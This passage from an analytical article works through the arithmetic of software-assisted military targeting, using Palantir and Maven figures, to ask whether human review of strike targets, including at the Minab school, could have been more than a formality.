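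Cukor estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. At that ratio, a target that took 100 minutes included three minutes of analysis. If software makes the analyst ten times faster, each target takes ten minutes, which leaves room for the original three minutes of analysis and seven to spare. A tenfold gain is therefore compatible with careful review. But removing all of the gathering would make the analyst at most 33 times faster (100 ÷ 3), so any larger gain would have to come from spending less time on analysis.

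Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has described a much larger gain. In a clip that Democracy Now! played, he said that 50 to 100 people had spent six months planning for about 1,000 targets in the second Gulf War, and that one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in Iran in two weeks. If everyone worked 40-hour weeks, his figures imply that the number of targets planned per hour of work rose more than 1,000-fold.

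- Second Gulf War: 50 people × 26 weeks × 40 hours ÷ 1,000 targets = 52 hours per target
- Iran: 1 person × 2 weeks × 40 hours ÷ 2,000 targets = 2.4 minutes per target

With 100 people, the first figure would be 104 hours. Even if the one person in the second case worked 12 hours a day, every day, each target would get only five minutes. If that person was meant to vet the targets, the vetting was a formality. Sankar more likely meant a narrower task, such as matching weapons to targets that others had already approved, in which case his comparison is not evidence of how carefully anyone checked the targets.

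Critics argue that review at this speed becomes a formality whatever the rules require. The 86-second figure is weak evidence for this, because it measures how fast missiles and bombs hit targets, not how long people spent reviewing them. Staff had prepared many of the first day's targets long beforehand and could review many at once. The DIA and NGA have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands, according to the Times.

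At ten minutes per site, checking a recent image of 1,000 opening targets would have taken 167 hours, or one eight-hour day for 21 analysts. The military spent 30 days moving forces into position. Full vetting would have taken longer, because the list had more than 1,000 targets and identifying the users of a plain warehouse can take days. One person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume could have overwhelmed the staff. But a painted playground is visible in a quick look, so ten minutes might have been enough at Minab.

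The events before the first missile give the critics better evidence. Three people told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting because of the operation's speed and scale. Zee News reports that officials also said the pace had left less time for checks. Commanders bypassed warnings that would have taken time to resolve. As officials say, people did approve the targets, but the approval at Minab did not include the crucial check.

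Software could have made such checks easier by freeing analysts from clerical work, but commanders seem to have used much of the time saved to strike more targets. The department was also cutting the staff whose job was to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, according to Aydogan. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day would have had 29 seconds for each, while ten people splitting the work would have had nearly five minutes. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the top commanders Hegseth polled in 2025 all wanted to keep the wider program intact. By August 2026 the department was considering restoring part of it.

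Much less is known about the review of moving targets, where time is short. Hegseth said that American forces had carried out 200 dynamic strikes in a single night in late March. Over 12 hours, that is one every 3.6 minutes. The number of teams sharing the work isn't public. Ten teams could have spent an average of 36 minutes on each target, and two teams about seven.

Shanahan, who directed Maven in its first years, told the Post that a faster war and more pressure to find targets call for "checks and balances" that can catch mistakes. The simplest evidence that such checks were working would be the number of proposed targets that reviewers rejected. Rejecting 300 of the first 1,300 would clearly show some judgement, whereas rejecting only three would suggest that the review was close to automatic, since the school at Minab makes it hard to believe that the list was exceptionally good.
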